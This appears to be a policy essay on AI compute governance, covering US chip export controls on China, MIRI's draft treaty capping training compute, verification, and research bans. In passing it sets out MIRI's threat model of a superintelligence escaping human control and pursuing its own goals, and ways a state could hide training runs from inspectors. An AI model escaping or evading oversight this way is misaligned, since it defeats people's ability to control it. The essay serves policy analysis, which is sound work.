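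Chinese companies say that restrictions hurt them. When the United States moved against overseas chip rental in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed model releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The companies have a commercial reason to complain, but the spare capacity is stronger evidence that the data centres' customers needed the chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, which could make later restrictions less effective.

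### The rules in late 2026

For most of 2026, American policy on chip sales to China was looser than before. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company's shipments to China could not exceed half its shipments to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and eligible chips faced a 25% tariff. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips. Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

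China then imposed its own import restrictions to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, though several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping these products, without giving a reason.

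A rule on remote access took effect two days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" applies to one data centre or a linked group. It equals the combined speed of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies.

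Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on certain model weights. The Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system, but the government never enforced it. BIS claims that renting chips to Chinese companies abroad has been illegal since 2023, but Morrison Foerster calls this interpretation contestable.

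These rules may change again soon. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that some members of Congress want the power to review chip licences and that the House has passed a bill on remote access. President Trump, by contrast, has suggested that the United States might let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Algorithmic progress complicates that plan because it lets an outdated chip train far better models than it could when it was new.

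### What a limited supply can still do

At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 750 chips, the limit under the controls, would need about five months to repeat V3's training run. But V3 is now two years old. If the compute needed to match it has fallen by a factor of 3 each year, the same chips could now match it in 17 days, or in 37 hours if the factor is 10. No plausible limit on chips can keep a country from reproducing a two-year-old capability, and anyone who only wants to use V3 can download it.

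Training a new frontier model takes far more chips. If each chip performs 10²¹ FLOP a month, 750 chips would take about eleven years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could complete it in five days. Controls that prevent a country from assembling that many chips can therefore delay its most capable models, although distillation and better methods reduce the delay.

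The controls also limit how widely a country can use the models it has. Those 600,000 chips would fill 75,000 servers with eight chips each, enough to serve very many users or run very many automated researchers. Efficient methods let each server do more, but American servers benefit too. A state that wanted to search millions of programs for flaws would be limited by its supply of chips long after it had trained a model able to find them.

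Export controls do little to stop a small group, which needs a few servers at most and can rent them or buy them second-hand. Such groups depend mainly on open-weight models, and most of the best ones now come from Chinese companies. Export controls could therefore give defenders more time by delaying those releases. If a chip shortage delays Z.ai's next model by two months, defenders get up to two more months to fix their software, unless another developer releases a comparable model first.

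## International limits on training and on research

An international limit would hold back the leading AI developers too, unlike export controls, which hold back one country's developers while everyone else keeps training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of such a limit. The team, from MIRI, worries less about misuse than about artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They think such AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards it, for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to make it safe. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

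### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft regulates training according to how much compute it takes:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved techniques, and only after American and Chinese inspectors have seen the code and data and agreed in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

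The last rule covers models trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP already existed, many with open weights. The coalition could not stop people from running these models, but it could stop anyone from improving them with a large amount of further training.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and developers who reach it face a ban instead of extra duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that they generally set lower thresholds than legislation does. Scher and colleagues chose a number slightly below DeepSeek-V3's training compute, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The margin is small because V3 took only about 3.3 times the limit. Developers could match V3 within the limit after 13 months if the compute required falls 3× a year, or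 after six months if it falls 10× a year. V3 came out in December 2024, so they can probably do so already. Scher and colleagues warn in their draft that models trained at the limit could be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

Each country would have 120 days to move any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster at the limit, running at full speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone training outside the declared facilities could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

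People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could exempt safe projects such as medical tools and self-driving cars. The United States and China would each have a veto. In an emergency, the head of a technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

### A cap that has to keep falling

Barnett uses this draft as his model in *The Closing Window*. The table shows how quickly the draft's threshold for banning large training runs and its limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to keep restricting the same capability if research continued as before.

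| Yearly fall in the compute requirement | Ban after one year | Ban after three years | Time until the 16-chip limit falls to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 10²³ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 1.2 years |
| 20× | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 11 months |

The draft assumes a rate of 3×. A month later, in his MIRI study of catch-up progress, Scher put the likely rate for the coming year at 20×. At that rate, within a year inspectors would have to track individual data-centre chips, including those in universities and small companies.

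Barnett expects control through compute to fail once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. As a rough estimate, a gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could do about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If the first such model took 10²⁷ FLOP, the requirement would have to fall about 300,000-fold, which would take 11 to 12 years if it fell 3× a year and five and a half years if it fell 10× a year. Nobody knows how much compute the first such model would take, and a gaming card may not have enough memory to train it. But both periods are shorter than the decades that a halt might have to last. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

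Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He rates losing track of AI chips as difficult to reverse, and a failure of governments' monitoring equipment as reversible. He doesn't defend the first rating at length, but the reason is fairly clear. Governments can buy or seize chips, and chips eventually wear out, but a cheaper way to train a model may fit on a few pages, and no inspector can confirm that everyone has forgotten it. Barnett considers it an unsolved problem even to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model's weights, which are far larger than the description of a method.

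He also argues that governments should act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. He recommends that they track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. These steps require little compared with a halt and keep a halt possible for longer, but they don't slow algorithmic progress.

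### Finding a hidden training run

A ban works only if each government believes that the others are obeying it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors rerun part of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre must also show that any unexplained chip time is too short for a banned training run.

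Algorithmic progress makes limits on training harder to verify. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10²¹ FLOP a month, does about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of that work. If the ban's threshold fell to 10²³ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.9%.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that a group can send out text answers but can't exchange enough data to take part in a large training run. They judge that most of the technical methods need years of development, but that inspectors with physical access could often do the same job. Such inspections have some precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Unlike a limit on warheads, though,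 a limit on training compute would have to fall each year to hold AI capabilities at the same level as algorithms improve.

Distributed training makes it easier to hide a training run, because a developer could split the work among many clusters that are each too small for the agreement to cover. Barnett suggests several responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit further, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. All of them make monitoring more intrusive, and a skilled government might still disguise its traffic. Better algorithms add to the problem, because they make the run smaller and so reduce the number of clusters it needs. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

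### Would a cap slow the research?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a cap on it might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, investigated this using two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in one or both models, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments and recorded how fast the hardware was.

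| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.09 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's training data structures among many chips | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation in the Transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.6 |

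Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Some of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, although the tests may briefly need many chips.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if they had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored. At full speed, such a cluster could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about 42 minutes.

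Research is coming to need more compute and faster hardware, however. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the compute used in experiments rose 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware rose 2.1× a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so a strict limit could slow research more than it would have in the past. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He draws the same conclusion about American export controls, because rival states probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

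The study could be wrong in either direction. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in large models. But researchers under a strict limit would waste less compute and would probably look for ideas that need less of it to test. The study also leaves out post-training and the private methods of closed laboratories.

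It also gives every innovation equal weight, but half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the savings. If larger training runs drove much of what looks like algorithmic progress, as MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a cap on their size would reduce the gains even if researchers kept having ideas. The slower rate that Forethought calculated for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP illustrates this.

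MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a million times higher than that, though. Josephson points out that the most valuable innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale, and training V3 took only about three times as much compute as the limit would allow. Developers could therefore still benefit considerably from scale-dependent methods under the limit. They would lose more of that benefit each time governments lowered it.

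### Keeping efficiency methods secret

Since limits on hardware probably won't stop new ideas, laboratories or governments could try to stop the ideas from spreading. Felix Choussat makes a case for this in *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap*, a November 2025 essay that compares AI with cryptography.

In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000, or roughly $1 million in today's money, for each of its code-breaking machines. For three decades after the war, governments dominated cryptography because few others could afford to develop or run it. In the late 1970s, researchers at MIT published the encryption method RSA, which government researchers had secretly discovered a few years earlier. Most personal computers were too slow to run it until the early 1990s. After that, cheap hardware and the internet made it impossible for governments to keep strong encryption to themselves.

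Choussat thinks this ended well only because encryption mainly protects people. If code-breaking had improved faster than encryption, the same openness would have exposed banks, governments and private citizens to attack. AI can help attackers as well as defenders, and he expects dangerous models to spread by default as they become cheaper to train. Like Pilz and colleagues, he expects the largest developers to reach dangerous capabilities first, which creates what he calls a "nonproliferation window". Governments could lengthen this window by slowing the spread of both models and efficiency methods, for example through much stronger security at AI companies.

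His forecast of how long this window might last is less convincing. He assumes that training an AI to give expert scientific advice would take 10³⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency, and that the cost would fall to a few million dollars by the end of the 2030s. The 10³⁵ figure comes from an estimate of the compute needed to write scientific papers indistinguishable from an expert's, so it is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. Open models trained with far less compute already outscore experts on written biology tests.

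The comparison with cryptography also has limits. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) explains that the mathematics of encryption favours the defender. Doubling the length of a key roughly doubles the defender's work but increases the attacker's exponentially. Going from 64 bits to 128 multiplies the number of possible keys by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. He considers computer security much more balanced, and says the advantage can change sides overnight. The spread of encryption is therefore no reason to expect the spread of AI to turn out well. But a balanced contest doesn't favour attackers either, so Choussat's argument is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

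The effect of secrecy depends on how quickly outsiders make the same discoveries. Suppose the compute requirement falls 10× a year and half of that progress, on a logarithmic scale, comes from methods that laboratories keep secret, roughly the share in Mertens and colleagues' data. If outsiders never found those methods, their requirement would fall only about 3.2× a year, and a thousandfold fall would take six years instead of three. If they rediscovered each method after a year, their requirement would fall 10× a year, and they would stay about six months behind the laboratories.

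The second case is more realistic. *Is the Cat Out of the Bag*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI techniques are usually simple once someone has discovered them, and that knowledge of them spreads quickly even without theft. For example, the researchers at MIT discovered RSA without access to the secret work. Six months would still be valuable to defenders who now have only four to seven months to prepare. But the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so defenders probably have part of this benefit today.

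Secrecy also makes AI harder to study. Barnett could examine Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 only because Meta and DeepSeek had published so much about them. If every developer stopped publishing, outsiders would have little idea how fast the compute requirement was falling, and governments would not know how fast to lower a cap. Independent researchers would also find it harder to notice a flaw in a widely used method or to test whether a safety technique works on current systems. Companies could show their methods to government evaluators in confidence, but this would exclude most of the people who now find such problems.

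### Banning research

Scher and colleagues go further in their draft international agreement, which would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them, because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute.

Steady progress gives governments time to adjust the limits, but a sudden advance may not. By the 2024 estimate, the Transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that a cap on training compute would be useless. Barnett agrees that governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

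Such a ban would be hard to define. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to make AI systems follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful. A method that helps researchers understand a network could also help them train it more cheaply. The draft's definition of AI methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as better prompts, even though these can make a model more capable.

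A ban on research would be even harder to enforce than limits on training. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can work out an idea on paper and test it on hardware that nobody monitors. Scher and colleagues propose relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so a government would struggle to recruit many of the best ones without anyone noticing. Inspectors would also check the training runs they monitor for unapproved techniques, as a sign that someone had broken the ban.

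These methods might work against companies and universities, but they are weaker against a secret government programme, because a country that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified research too. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to take part. And if AI systems can do most of the research themselves, as leading companies intend, interviewing human researchers will reveal much less.

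A ban would give great power to whoever runs it. Under the draft, the American and Chinese governments would decide what everyone else may train and study. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. If it is far off, people would have to accept surveillance of researchers now to prevent a danger that might not appear for decades. Choussat accepts that governments must keep ultimate control of the most dangerous systems, but he wants them to divide that control among many people, as they do with nuclear weapons, so that no small group can misuse it.

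### Accepting that capabilities will spread

The alternative is to make society harder to attack, on the assumption that limits will eventually fail. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that AI is moving away from the large, closed models that governments have planned around, and that policies designed for those models may not work for later systems. Toner's adaptation buffer rests on similar reasoning. Under this approach, governments would pay for faster software repairs, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and improve their ability to detect and treat new diseases.

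Such measures have an important advantage over a cap because they work the same way whether an attacker trained, downloaded or stole a model. Governments don't need to know how fast algorithms are improving, and each country can start without waiting for its rivals. Many would be useful even if AI never made attacks more common, since criminals already exploit old software and natural diseases already cause pandemics.

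Scher and colleagues think resilience is worth having but not enough. They expect at least one future technology, possibly biological weapons, to be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. Even where defenders would win in the end, attackers may have better tools for a while. Choussat gives the example of a Windows flaw that hackers stole from the US National Security Agency in 2017. The agency had about a month to help Microsoft prepare a fix, but attackers still used the flaw a few months later to cause more than $10 billion in damage.

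Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides fear different things. Better software and disease control can limit what human attackers do with AI, but they offer much less protection against a superintelligence that pursues its own goals, which is MIRI's main concern. People who think such a system is near have a reason to want a halt despite its drawbacks. Those who worry mainly about criminals and terrorists have more reason to put resilience first, because a cap on new training would not remove open models that people have already downloaded.
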